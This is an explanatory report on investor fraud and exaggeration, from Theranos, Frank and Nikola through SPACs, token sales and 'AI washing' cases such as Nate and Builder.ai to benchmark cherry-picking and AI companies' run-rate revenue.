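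That is well below the 3.4% a year that Dyck's earlier study found among large public companies, but outsiders examine private companies much less. The newer study therefore looked at companies that had just listed, when all of them come under scrutiny. Venture-backed companies were 4.4 percentage points more likely than similar companies to face a class action within two years, a gap equal to 54% of the average rate. These are allegations, as in the earlier study, but the pattern held for the more serious lawsuits alone.

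Start-ups that first raised money when investors were paying high prices in their industry were more likely to commit fraud later. This fits the theory that fraud grows when investors are confident. Companies whose founders controlled the board were 88% more likely to commit fraud than others. Founders accused of fraud went on to start as many new venture-backed companies as similar founders who had not been, so other investors did little to punish them.

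### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes left Stanford University at nineteen and founded Theranos in 2003. She said its portable analyser could run a full range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger. The company named a version of the machine after Thomas Edison, who had complained in 1883 that work on storage batteries brought out a man's "latent capacity for lying".

Theranos's analyser could perform only a few tests, and the company ran most patients' tests on other companies' machines, some of which it had modified. According to the SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018), the company raised more than $700 million. Theranos told investors that its 2014 revenue would exceed $100 million, but it was a little over $100,000. It also told them that the US military was using the analyser in Afghanistan, which was never true.

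At demonstrations, Theranos staff pricked a visitor's finger and then often tested the blood out of sight on another company's machine. Henry Friend had used the same method to sell electric sugar. Holmes also put the logos of drug companies such as Pfizer on reports Theranos had written, so investors thought outside experts had approved the technology. Her board included two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, who were not qualified to judge a blood test, just as the earl Hooley recruited was not qualified to judge a tyre. Many venture funds declined to invest when Holmes would not explain the technology, but she raised money from rich families.

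The *Wall Street Journal* exposed Theranos in October 2015, with help from former employees. Government inspectors then found serious faults in its laboratory, and the company had to void or correct nearly a million tests.

Holmes settled with the SEC in 2018 without admitting fraud, paying $500,000 and giving up control of the company. An SEC official said at the time that innovators must tell investors what their technology "can do today, not just what they hope it might do". At her criminal trial Holmes testified that she had believed in the analyser. Essentially the same defence had succeeded for the directors in *Derry v Peek*, but it did not easily explain the logos. In January 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors, but not patients. A judge sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison and ordered her to pay $452 million in restitution. ABC News' *Elizabeth Holmes asks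 Trump administration to commute her prison sentence* (2026) reported that she asked for a shorter sentence in January 2026. Faheid (2026), in *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year*, reported that officials have approved her move to a halfway house in August 2027.

### Frank

Frank was a website that helped American students fill in the government's financial aid form. In 2021 its founder, Charlie Javice, offered it to banks that wanted young customers. She told JPMorgan Chase that 4,265,085 people had opened accounts, giving their names, email addresses and phone numbers. That figure was the number of visitors to the website, and only about 300,000 people had accounts. JPMorgan had 4 to 4.5 million customers in that market, so it thought the purchase could double that number.

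*Headed To Jail. Judge Denies Charlie Javice's Bid to Overturn Fraud Conviction*, a post on the blog Frank on Fraud (unrelated to the company), reproduces Judge Alvin Hellerstein's opinion, which describes what happened next. JPMorgan asked to check the customer data. Javice refused on privacy grounds, so the bank proposed that Acxiom, a data company, check it instead. Frank's chief engineer refused to invent four million records. Javice then turned to a mathematics professor she knew from college, who generated them by computer from about 293,000 real ones. Acxiom reported that every record had a name, an email address and a phone number, but it had not checked whether the people existed. Three days later JPMorgan agreed to buy Frank for $175 million.

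Javice and a colleague, Olivier Amar, also bought a list of real students from a marketing company and later gave it to JPMorgan as part of Frank's customer data. In July 2022 the bank emailed the supposed customers, and only 28% of the messages arrived, compared with the usual 98%. Acxiom could have sent a test mailing before the sale without showing the bank any names, and the results would probably have exposed the fraud. An investor with a small stake in Frank might never have discovered the fraud, because only the owner was likely to email the customers.

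In March 2025 a jury convicted Javice and Amar on every count. A judge sentenced Javice to more than seven years in prison that September and ordered her to pay about $300 million. JPMorgan is also trying to recover $45 million from three of Frank's investors. The investors say the bank gave up those claims, according to Law360's *JPMorgan Can't Reclaim $45M For Frank Fraud, Investors Say*.

### Nikola

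Trevor Milton founded Nikola to build trucks that ran on batteries and hydrogen. In December 2016 he unveiled a prototype, the Nikola One, and told the audience that it "fully functions and works". According to the U.S. Department of Justice indictment, the prototype had no gears or motors. A cable connected it to the wall, and staff worked the headlights by remote control.

In 2017 a film crew towed Nikola's prototype truck to the top of a hill, released the brakes and filmed it rolling down. Trevor Milton, the company's founder, had Nikola post the footage the following January with a caption describing the truck as "in motion", and the road looked flat. Nikola later argued, correctly, that it had never said the truck was moving under its own power, but the video was still misleading. Milton also described truck reservations as binding orders worth billions of dollars, although customers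 could cancel most of them at any time.

In June 2020 Nikola went public by merging with a listed shell company. The deal brought in $525 million from large investors, and Milton's own shares were soon worth about $8.5 billion, although Nikola had not sold any trucks. Prosecutors said that these investors could inspect the books and question the engineers before buying, and could sell at a profit while the public was still relying on Milton's claims. Some small investors lost their retirement savings.

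Hindenburg Research, a short seller, published a 67-page report on Nikola in September 2020, two days after Nikola announced a deal with General Motors, according to FreightWaves' *Nikola founder sentenced to 4 years on fraud convictions*. Wansley thinks the company might never have been exposed if it had stayed private. Journalists exposed Theranos while it was private, but only twelve years after its founding, whereas Hindenburg published its report three months after Nikola listed. Milton, Nikola's founder, had worried about short sellers. The day before Nikola announced the merger, he emailed a director that winning over small investors prevented short selling.

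Nikola agreed to pay the SEC $125 million. A jury convicted Milton in 2022, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to four years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Trevor Milton Sentenced To Four Years In Prison For Securities Fraud Scheme*. In March 2025, while Milton was appealing, President Donald Trump gave him a full pardon, saying that Milton had done nothing wrong and that prosecutors had targeted him for supporting Trump. The pardon ended any chance of criminal restitution, of which prosecutors had sought more than $660 million, according to Lewis's *The Sins Not Even Trump Can Pardon* (2026).

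Nikola had gone bankrupt the month before. In September 2026 a federal judge in Arizona ruled that the pardon did not protect Milton from investors' civil claims, as Law360's *Ex-Nikola CEO's Pardon Doesn't Let Him Beat Investor Suit* reports. Investors who sue bear the cost and delay themselves. Milton has also failed to overturn a $167.7 million arbitration award that Nikola won against him.

### Mergers with listed shell companies

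The shell company that merged with Nikola was a special purpose acquisition company, or SPAC. A SPAC has no business of its own. It sells shares to the public, lists them on a stock exchange, and looks for a private company to merge with. That company then takes over the SPAC's listing.

A SPAC's organisers can be better off with a bad merger than with none. Suppose a SPAC sells 20 million shares at $10 each and puts the $200 million in a trust. Its organisers typically get another 5 million shares for about $25,000. If they find no merger within about two years, the investors get their money back and the organisers' shares are worthless. If they find one and the price then falls to $4, the investors who kept their shares have lost 60%, but the organisers have shares worth $20 million.

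A merger also let a company say more about itself. In an ordinary flotation, a "quiet period" stops executives from promoting the shares beyond what is in the prospectus. Milton was not subject to one, so he could give interviews and go on podcasts.

Companies seldom publish forecasts in an ordinary initial public offering, because buyers can sue over a false prospectus without proving intent or recklessness, and a 1995 law that protects many forecasts from lawsuits does not cover these offerings. A SPAC, a shell company that lists on an exchange and then merges with a private business, was already public, so lawyers commonly advised that the law did cover forecasts made for its merger. A company with no sales could therefore show investors forecasts of billions of dollars in revenue. *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* (2022), by Elizabeth Blankespoor and colleagues, found that only about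 a third of the companies they could check had met their revenue forecasts.

The case for allowing forecasts was reasonable. A young company's value depends on its future, and in ordinary IPOs analysts often gave forecasts privately to big clients. Publishing them at least let small investors see the same numbers.

In January 2024 the SEC withdrew the legal protection for SPAC forecasts. Companies could still publish them but had to explain their main assumptions. The private company also had to sign the merger filing, which made it and its directors liable for false statements much as in an ordinary flotation. Organisers had to disclose their pay and how much their cheap shares diluted other shareholders. By then the boom had ended, with new SPAC listings down from 613 in 2021 to 31 in 2023. The rules would have done little about Milton's worst lies, which were about an existing truck and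 were already illegal.

### Token sales

In 2017 thousands of start-ups began raising money from the public without selling shares. In an initial coin offering, a company published a "white paper" describing a planned online service and sold digital tokens that buyers could supposedly spend on it. The tokens were recorded on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers, and buyers could often resell them within weeks. Most tokens gave holders no stake in the company.

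Estimates of fraud in token sales vary widely because researchers counted different things. The most quoted estimate, published in 2018 by the advisory firm Satis Group, classed 78% of offerings as scams. Satis counted any project that had asked for money with no intention of developing anything, or that people online considered a scam. Many of these projects had raised almost nothing, and scams received only 11% of the money, about $1.3 billion. Nearly half of that was $600 million that a project called AriseBank claimed to have raised. Prosecutors later put its investors' losses at about $4 million, so Satis had probably included money that AriseBank lied about raising.

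In 2018 the *Wall Street Journal* examined documents from 1,450 coin offerings and found warning signs in 271 (19%), such as copied white papers, promises of guaranteed returns and invented executives. The economists Hugo Benedetti and Leonard Kostovetsky collected data on 4,003 completed and planned offerings. An early version of their paper, *Digital Tulips?*, reported that only 44% of the start-ups survived for 120 days after their token sales, judging by activity on Twitter. That figure is weak evidence of fraud, because honest projects also fail.

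*Coin-Operated Capitalism* (Cohney and colleagues, 2019) compared what issuers had promised in the 50 token offerings that raised the most money in 2017 with the software that controlled the tokens. Many issuers had not promised to stop insiders from enriching themselves, and some who had promised this did not write the limits into the code. A significant fraction had kept an undisclosed power to change the tokens' rules. The code was often public, but most buyers could not read it. A 2022 study of token fraud by Lars Hornuf and colleagues found it extremely difficult to predict which offerings would be fraudulent from what buyers could see at the time.

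These results suggest that dishonest offerings were common but that most of the money went to other projects, many of which still failed.

### Adding "blockchain" to the name

Some listed companies joined the crypto boom by changing their names. In December 2017 the Long Island Iced Tea Corporation, a drinks company, announced that it would become Long Blockchain, and its shares nearly tripled that day. It never built a working blockchain business. The SEC later cancelled the registration of its shares and accused three men of insider trading before the announcement, a charge that did not require proving that the new name was a lie.

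*Riding the Blockchain Mania* (Cheng and colleagues, 2019) studied the first regulatory filings in which American listed companies mentioned blockchain. Shares jumped even when a company had only vague plans, especially if the price of bitcoin was rising, but most of the gain disappeared within about a month. The gains from adopting ".com" names had lasted longer.

### Applying the existing law

In July 2017 the SEC applied existing securities law to crypto tokens in a report on The DAO, an online investment fund that had sold about $150 million of tokens the year before. The report used a test from a 1946 Supreme Court case about shares in orange groves. Under that test, something is a security if people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from other people's efforts. The SEC concluded that the tokens met the test and that The DAO should have registered them or qualified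 for an exemption, but it brought no charges.

Charging issuers with selling unregistered securities let the SEC act quickly, without having to prove that they had lied. In December 2017 it stopped Munchee, a restaurant-review app, from selling $15 million of unregistered tokens, and Munchee returned the money it had collected. Penalties for larger companies could be small relative to the amount raised. Block.one, which raised about $4 billion, paid a $24 million penalty in 2019.

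Token sellers complained that the old test for a security was too vague for a token that people might buy either to use or to resell. In July 2023 a federal judge ruled that Ripple had broken the law by selling its tokens directly to institutions, but not by selling them anonymously on exchanges. The ruling gave professional buyers more protection than the public, which is the opposite of what disclosure rules are meant to do.

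The largest crypto fraud case of the period involved a private start-up, the exchange FTX. It raised more than $1.8 billion from investors while secretly passing customers' deposits to a trading firm owned by its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted him a year later. In September 2026 he asked the Supreme Court to review the case, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*.

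## False claims about what AI products can do, 2018–2026

AI start-ups usually had a product that people could try, whereas many token sellers in 2017 had only a description of software they promised to write. A shopper tapped a button and the shoes arrived, or a driver spoke to a menu board and got the right burger. Investors could not see how much of the work the software had done, and regulators have accused several companies of hiding the fact that people did some of it.

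### The Nate case

Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018 and ran it from New York. Its app let people "skip the checkout" on any shopping website. A customer buying trainers, for example, clicked "buy" in the app, which then chose the size, filled in the address and payment details and confirmed the order. Saniger told investors that AI did all this, except in a few awkward cases. In April 2025 federal prosecutors and the SEC charged him with fraud. He denies the charges, and the account that follows is the government's.

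Saniger had bought AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but the technology never completed purchases reliably. According to the Justice Department's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, which summarises the indictment, the share of orders the app completed automatically was "effectively zero percent". Hundreds of contractors, mostly at a call centre in the Philippines, entered the orders by hand.

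In February 2020 an employee of a venture fund asked Saniger how often a human had to get involved "today". The SEC's civil complaint (2025) quotes his answer that success "ranges from 93% to 97%", the best-known figure in the case, and was above 99% on the sites his target customers used most. People were then completing virtually every order. The fund invested $4 million five weeks later. Another fund, which had heard that the average order took ten seconds, had invested $4 million a few days before that.

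Saniger's answer covered "the automation piece only" and assumed a user base that represented the whole world, so his lawyers may argue that it described how the software ought to perform. That would be an odd way to answer a question about the present. The pitch document is harder to explain, because it described Nate as "able to transact online without human intervention".

In June 2021 Nate raised about $34 million more. In its new pitch document, it said its neural networks could "transact on websites in the same way consumers do". On 11 June an employee wrote to Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares to one of the new investors that month. The SEC puts the total raised at over $42 million, and prosecutors put it at more than $40 million.

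Investors cared about the automation rate because it determined how much the company could earn on each order and how many people it would have to hire to grow. If an app earns $1 an order and software completes the order for 2 cents, the company keeps 98 cents and can handle ten times as many orders without hiring anyone. If a worker paid $5 an hour spends six minutes on each order instead, the order costs 50 cents to complete, and ten times as many orders need ten times as many workers. The National's *Founder who used Filipino workers instead of AI to run app charged* (2025) describes how Nate pitched its ability to operate without people as the way it would grow.

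Start-ups often have people stand in for a machine to find out whether customers want a service before building it. This is not dishonest in itself, and investors who know about it can decide whether to fund the test. According to the SEC, Nate deliberately hid the practice from its investors. Engineers had to stand by during demonstrations to make sure that test purchases went through. A "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses let workers finish those people's orders promptly. Saniger restricted access to the dashboard that showed the automation rate and told employees that the figure was a trade secret.

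An investor who bought something through the app was therefore like Henry Friend's visitors, who could examine the refined sugar but had not seen where it came from. Investors might have learned more by placing orders from an email address that Nate did not know and timing them, or by asking for a list of the company's largest suppliers, where a call centre with hundreds of workers would probably have appeared.

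A natural disaster in the Philippines in October 2021 created a backlog of orders, according to a passage of the indictment that PhilSTAR Life quotes. Saniger had an employee set up a second call centre in Romania. With the holiday season approaching, he also told his engineers to write bots, simple programs that follow fixed steps on websites they were written for. The bots automated some orders, but he had earlier told investors that Nate did not use "dumb bots", and had explained in his first pitch document that bots crash whenever a shop changes its pages.

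In 2022, three years before the indictment, the technology news site The Information reported that Nate was using human labour (Morris, 2025, *A tech CEO has been charged with fraud*). Nate could not raise its next funding round and closed in January 2023. The SEC says Nate's investors got nothing back.

Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025 and was free on a $250,000 bond that let him live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a law firm's briefing from June, calls his case the first of its kind to head for trial instead of a settlement. The charges remain unproved, and the court had set a September deadline for motions and a conference for 5 November 2026.

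Prosecutors accept in the indictment that automating purchases "was always the goal", which concedes part of what an honest-belief defence would need. But Saniger's statements were about what the app was doing at the time, so a sincere ambition is no defence to them. Prosecutors seldom get written evidence of scienter like the message of June 2021.

### Lies about AI and ordinary false accounts

The table lists seven other companies that people often cite alongside Nate. Several of them settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the entries for Joonko and AllHere are allegations.

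| Company | Claim | Reality, according to investigators | Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, investment adviser | Machine learning on clients' data helped pick investments | It had not used the data this way | Its own admission to SEC examiners | $225,000 penalty, 2024 |
| Global Predictions, investment adviser | "First regulated AI financial advisor" | It could not support the claim | No documents to back it | $175,000 penalty, 2024 |
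| Joonko, recruitment | More than 100 corporate customers for its AI matching | Far fewer | Forged bank statements and a forged contract | Founder charged, 2024 |
| Kubient, advertising | Its AI stopped about 300% more advertising fraud than rivals | The company had analysed no actual data | Invented test reports; chief executive's guilty plea | A year and a day in prison, 2025 |
| Presto, drive-through ordering | AI took orders without staff | Most orders needed human help | Company filings about off-site workers | Cease-and-desist order, 2025 |
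| AllHere, school chatbots | Revenue of $3.7 million in 2020 | About $11,000 | The company's finances | Founder charged, 2024 |
| Builder.ai, app building | Sales of about $220 million in 2024 | About $55 million | Internal review | Insolvency, 2025 |

Delphia, Global Predictions and Presto misdescribed their technology. Weil's *Recent SEC and DOJ Enforcement Actions and Charges* reports that the SEC charged Presto with making misleading statements about its speech recognition. Presto's early drive-through installations used another company's system. Presto had gone public through a SPAC, and Labaton's *The Rise of AI Washing* lists the cease-and-desist order against it among the SEC's main AI cases.

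By contrast, the Justice Department's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024) accuses AllHere's founder of "inflating the company's financials". The company did make a chatbot, which the Los Angeles school district launched. An AI expert could have rated the chatbot highly and still missed the alleged fraud, which a day with the bank statements would have exposed. Joonko's founder was likewise accused mainly of inventing customers and revenue, and the head of SEC enforcement at the time called that case "old school fraud using new school buzzwords".

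Kubient belongs in both groups. Early in 2020 it agreed with another company that each would pay the other about $1.3 million for services. Kubient was to run the other company's data through KAI, its fraud-detection program. It never did, and its chief executive had staff write reports with made-up results. The company then used the reports as proof of the revenue for its auditors and as proof of the AI for investors in its flotation. KAI was real software, but those investors could not have known how well it worked, because the test the company described never took place.

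Counting accounting fraud at AI companies as AI washing makes AI washing look like a bigger and newer problem than it is. The remedy for accounting fraud is mostly the same at an AI company as it was at a railway or a telephone company. Outsiders need a new kind of skill only when the lie is about what the software does.

Some accusations are dropped. *AI Washing*, an article from the law firm Wiley, describes a class action against the medical data company Tempus. A short seller's report in May 2025 had questioned the company's accounts and its AI, and its shares fell about 19%. The lead plaintiff dropped the case that October because it lacked enough information to meet the strict standard that Congress set in 1995. The withdrawal doesn't show whether Tempus lied.

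### The story of Builder.ai's 700 engineers

Builder.ai, a London company with backing from Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, said that customers could order an app almost as easily as a pizza. An AI assistant called Natasha would talk through what they wanted, and the company would assemble the app. When the company collapsed in May 2025, a claim spread on social media, and then in the news, that Natasha had been 700 engineers in India pretending to be a machine.

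The software writer Gergely Orosz spoke to former Builder.ai engineers for his newsletter, *The Pragmatic Engineer*, and concluded that the viral story of human engineers typing Natasha's code was false. Natasha was a program that used other companies' language models, and a team of about fifteen people had worked on it. Builder.ai also employed or hired hundreds of developers, many of them in India, to write and finish customers' apps. The viral story is also implausible because no engineer can read a request and type a screenful of code in a few seconds.

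In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Builder.ai, then called Engineer.ai, had exaggerated how much of its app building was automatic and relied heavily on human engineers. So the company probably did overstate its AI, roughly as Presto did, years before it collapsed. But problems in its accounts caused the collapse. New managers found that sales had been far below what lenders and investors had been told, a creditor seized $37 million, and the company could not pay its staff.

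The story that Builder.ai's chatbot was fake spread because it was funny and because Nate's founder had faced similar charges a month earlier. Articles then cited it as a leading example of AI washing. Anyone who counts cases from press reports, as several researchers have done for fraud in general, would now record Builder.ai as having lied about its technology, although the best-supported charge against it concerns revenue.

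### Claims made to customers

In the United States, a different agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), protects people who buy a product. It can act against deceptive advertising without proving scienter, and it can treat a misleading impression as a false claim even if every sentence is true. Troutman Pepper Locke's *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026) counts 13 FTC actions over AI washing by August 2026.

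In the clearest cases, advertised accuracy can be compared with test results. Workado advertised a tool that it said recognised AI-written text with 98% accuracy. The FTC said independent tests found it 53% accurate on general writing, hardly better than chance. IntelliVision advertised its face-recognition software as among the most accurate on the market, but it did not rank in the top hundred in tests by the US standards agency.

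Other sellers had no measurements to support their claims. DoNotPay called its service "the world's first robot lawyer" but, according to the FTC, had never tested whether its work matched a human lawyer's. It paid $193,000. K&L Gates' *Hype Responsibly* (2025) quotes DoNotPay's acknowledgement that it "did not have sufficient proof" for the comparison. A customer with a parking fine might lose little from such a claim, but the FTC's case against Evolv, which sold AI weapon scanners to schools, was more serious. The FTC accused Evolv of overstating how well the scanners found weapons and ignored harmless objects. In one school, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student later used to stab another student. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts.

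Global Investigations Review's *US enforcement agencies intensify scrutiny of AI washing* (2025) also lists cases against Automators and Ascend Ecom, which sold people ready-made online shops that AI would supposedly run at a profit. Alto Litigation's *AI Washing Revisited* describes a similar seller, Empire, which told customers they could be "on the road to replacing your full-time income". Its programme took many hours of the customers' own work, and any income was far from certain. In May 2025 a court order banned Empire from selling it. Promoters made much the same promises before AI, and here too the technology was mostly used for marketing.

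Rytr is also on the list, but the term AI washing fits it poorly because its writing tool worked. The FTC objected that the tool could produce detailed customer reviews full of invented facts.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals an AI system that summarised patients' records for doctors and nurses. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is a statement that an AI system makes up. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement after an investigation found that the company's figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces paid no penalty and denied making false claims. It agreed to explain how it calculated such figures and to tell hospitals about harmful uses of its product.

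That claim would be hard to support. If a checker finds no errors in a sample, the true rate could still be as high as about three divided by the sample size, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, Pieces would have needed doctors to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours of work, or more than twelve years for one doctor working full-time. A hospital could have asked how many summaries the company had checked and judged the answer without any knowledge of AI.

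Competitors can also sue under the Lanham Act, the federal law on false advertising between businesses. A company that calls its product "AI-powered" when it contains no AI has made a literally false claim, so a rival can win without a survey showing that customers believed it, and may get a court to stop the advertisements before trial. Rivals understand the product and gain from exposing the false claim. Short sellers are the main other group with both that knowledge and that incentive, but they cannot bet against a private company.

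### Measuring AI talk against AI investment

Court cases cover only the companies that were caught, so researchers have tried to measure exaggeration across whole stock markets. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (Wen and Guo, 2026) studied about 2,300 companies listed in mainland China from 2018 to mid-2025. It left out banks and software companies to focus on businesses such as manufacturers, for which AI was a new selling point.

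To score each company's talk about AI, the researchers counted uses of 142 AI terms in its reports and investor presentations. They then had a vision-language model, an AI that reads images and text together, judge whether the charts supported the words. A diagram with measured results lowered the score, and a stock picture of a glowing brain next to grand claims raised it. On 500 documents, the model's ratings agreed fairly closely with human readers' ratings (correlation 0.81).

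The score for investment combined the quality of a company's patents, its spending on software and data that auditors had accepted as assets, and the share of its pay that went to technical staff. Wen and Guo classed a company as AI washing in a given quarter if its talk was in the top 30% of its industry and its investment over the next year was in the bottom half. They found AI washing in 12.4% of cases and cite a similar American study that found 10.8%.

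Those percentages do not measure how many companies lie. If talk and investment were unrelated, 15% of cases (half of 30%) would meet both conditions by chance. The actual figure, 12.4%, is a little lower because companies that talk more about AI tend to invest somewhat more. But when a company began to talk about AI more than it used to, its investment did not rise over the following year, and it fell slightly among companies short of money.

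In the week around a company's results, each additional standard deviation of talk about AI (roughly the gap between an average company and one that talks more than five-sixths of the others) was associated with a share price gain of about 1.2% relative to the market. The gain was about the same whether or not investment followed the talk. Over 180 days, it disappeared. Among companies classed as AI washing, each additional standard deviation of talk was associated with a return about 7 percentage points lower over that period, while companies that had invested heavily did well regardless of what they had said.

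Wen and Guo interpret this as investors discovering the exaggeration. They may be right, and they also found that long-term institutions such as pension funds sold these shares while short-term traders bought them. But the classification uses investment in the year after the talk, which overlaps with the 180 days. A company that lost a big customer, cut its research and saw its shares fall would enter the data as an exaggerator that investors had punished. The investment score is also a poor measure of AI use at companies that get their AI from suppliers. A factory that buys an excellent inspection system may own no patents and employ no AI engineers, yet its enthusiastic annual report could be true.

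Their most telling result is that the companies they classed as AI washing had also talked more than their rivals about blockchain and the metaverse between 2017 and 2021, with no sign of real business afterwards. Some managements evidently talk up whatever technology is in the news. An investor could check a company for this habit in half an hour by reading its old annual reports.

*Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026), by the same two researchers, describes a system for spotting suspect claims. It compares a company's reports, pictures and videos of results calls with evidence that is harder to fake, such as patent filings, job advertisements and purchases of computing equipment. Chinese regulators had confirmed a violation involving statements about AI in 1,247 of the 88,412 company-quarters studied, or 1.4%. That is a minimum, since regulators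 miss cases, but it is about a ninth of the proportion that the other study classed as AI washing. Most of what such studies detect is probably vague optimism that American courts would call puffery.

### Edited demonstrations and chosen scores

Large AI companies seldom need to invent a product, because they can mislead by choosing which results to show. In December 2023 Google released a video in which its Gemini model appeared to watch a person's hands and talk with the person in real time. When the person made the signs for rock, paper and scissors, Gemini seemed to recognise the game at once. But Google had given the model still photographs and typed prompts, including a hint that it was looking at a game. The answers were the model's own, and Google disclosed in a note with the video that it had shortened them and removed delays. Google explained the method in a separate post, but most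 viewers saw only the video.

The Gemini video was much less deceptive than Nikola's truck video, since Gemini could identify the game from pictures. But it misled people about how fast the model was and how much help it needed, which would both matter to a business planning to use it.

Companies can easily select favorable test scores, too, though scores look more reliable than videos. Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking, is based on people's choices between answers from two unnamed chatbots. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's new model, Llama 4 Maverick, took second place. Meta had tuned this version for conversation. The publicly downloadable version later ranked 32nd. Meta's announcement had mentioned that the entry was experimental, but few people who repeated the ranking mentioned it.

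*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena before launching Llama 4. Suppose 27 chatbots are equally good and chance moves each one's score by about 10 points either way. The highest score will typically be about 20 points above that chatbot's true level. A company that publishes only that score misleads its readers even though the result is real, much like a fund manager who starts 27 funds and advertises only the one that did best.

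An outside tester can catch this by running the released product. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems assembled by the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch tested the version that customers could use the following April, it scored about 10%. The announced result had come from a version that used more computing power. OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath and could see most of the problems, and Epoch had not told all the mathematicians who wrote them about this arrangement. Epoch published the lower score anyway, but a tester that depends on the company it tests has the same conflict of interest that Arthur Andersen had as Enron's auditor.

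### Claims that outsiders can check

Readers can check some recent AI results without trusting the company, because the results are mathematical proofs written in Lean. Lean is a computer language for writing proofs in such detail that a small program can check every step. Anyone can download the proof and run the program, which rejects any proof with a gap. Readers still have to confirm that the Lean statement is the real conjecture and not an easier one, but that means studying a page or so of definitions instead of a proof that may run to hundreds of pages.

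In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately, along with a version that the proof checker Lean can verify. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. The Lean check establishes that the theorem is true, but readers still rely on OpenAI for whether a machine found the proof, how many attempts failed and what the work cost. The explanation that fits Nate, hidden workers typing in shoe orders, is far-fetched here because nobody knew how to prove the conjecture.

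Few commercial claims can be checked in Lean. More often, a company says that its model has improved sharply at some skill, while only a few customers have access to it. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations, citing its ability to hack software. Such an announcement is both a public warning and an advertisement, and sceptics suspected that the wish to advertise had shaped the warning.

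In June 2026, Epoch AI assessed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It separated two skills that the publicity had tended to conflate, finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it, which means turning it into a working attack. Epoch concluded that Mythos was a real jump in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. These separate findings are much more useful to a company deciding how quickly to repair its software than a simple verdict that the claims were true or false.

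### Claims that come true later

AI has improved so much since 2018 that it can now do many of the things companies once falsely claimed it could. Later models exceeded both of o3's scores on FrontierMath. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could open a shopping website, choose goods and fill in the order form, then hand control back to the customer to pay. By then, general-purpose software could do much of what Saniger is accused of falsely claiming Nate did in 2021.

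That does not excuse the earlier claim. Investors in 2021 were deciding what to pay for a system that supposedly existed, and courts judge a statement by the facts on the day investors relied on it. De Forest's promises of transatlantic speech were false for the same reason. Saniger could have told the funds that people were completing the orders while his engineers tried to automate the work. Some would probably still have invested at a lower price, knowing that the money might run out before the research was finished.

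Fast progress also makes it more likely that a company's product will match an exaggerated claim before anyone checks it. Nate, which said its app used AI to complete online purchases, closed two years before OpenAI released Operator, an AI agent that could shop online.

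## Revenue, circular deals and pre-listing shares in the AI boom

Customers want what the largest AI companies sell. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $41 million in 2023 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. The disputes about these companies mostly concern how to count such sales and whose money pays for them. Prosecutors and regulators also say that sellers cheated people who handed over savings to buy stakes in the companies.

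### Run-rate revenue

Until Anthropic published a prospectus in October 2026, outsiders knew it and its rival OpenAI mostly by their run-rate revenue, an annual projection from recent sales. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by the investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), Anthropic's formula in the prospectus multiplies the last 28 days of metered sales, where customers pay for what they use, by 13 and adds one month's subscriptions multiplied by 12. OpenAI's method is similar, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*.

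Suppose a company made $100 million in metered sales over the last 28 days and earns $50 million a month from subscriptions. Its annual run rate is $1.3 billion (13 × $100 million) plus $600 million (12 × $50 million), or $1.9 billion. If it has been growing fast, its revenue over the past year may have been less than half of that.

Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, but the company had sold only $4.6 billion over the year. The run rate was also a poor forecast, because Anthropic sold nearly twice that amount in the next six months. In November 2026 it reported a run rate of $81 billion, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*. Its sales over the twelve months to September were about $35 billion.

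A run rate can mislead even when every sale behind it is real. If a large customer spends $200 million in one month on a project it will never repeat, the formula turns that into $2.6 billion a year. Sales to businesses that pay by usage may not continue either. These businesses supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and many of their contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

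Some sceptics thought Anthropic's figures were untrue. In May the programmer Willison (2026) replied that Anthropic had announced them while raising $65 billion, that lying to those investors would be securities fraud, and that a prospectus would soon expose any lie. The argument about securities fraud is weak, since Theranos gave its investors false revenue figures despite that risk. The argument about the prospectus is stronger, and the figures can now be checked against it. The table compares the run rates with four times the sales Anthropic later filed for the same quarter.

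| Date | Run rate, $ billion | Quarter's sales × 4, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025 | 9 | 8 |
| End of March 2026 | More than 27 | 19 |
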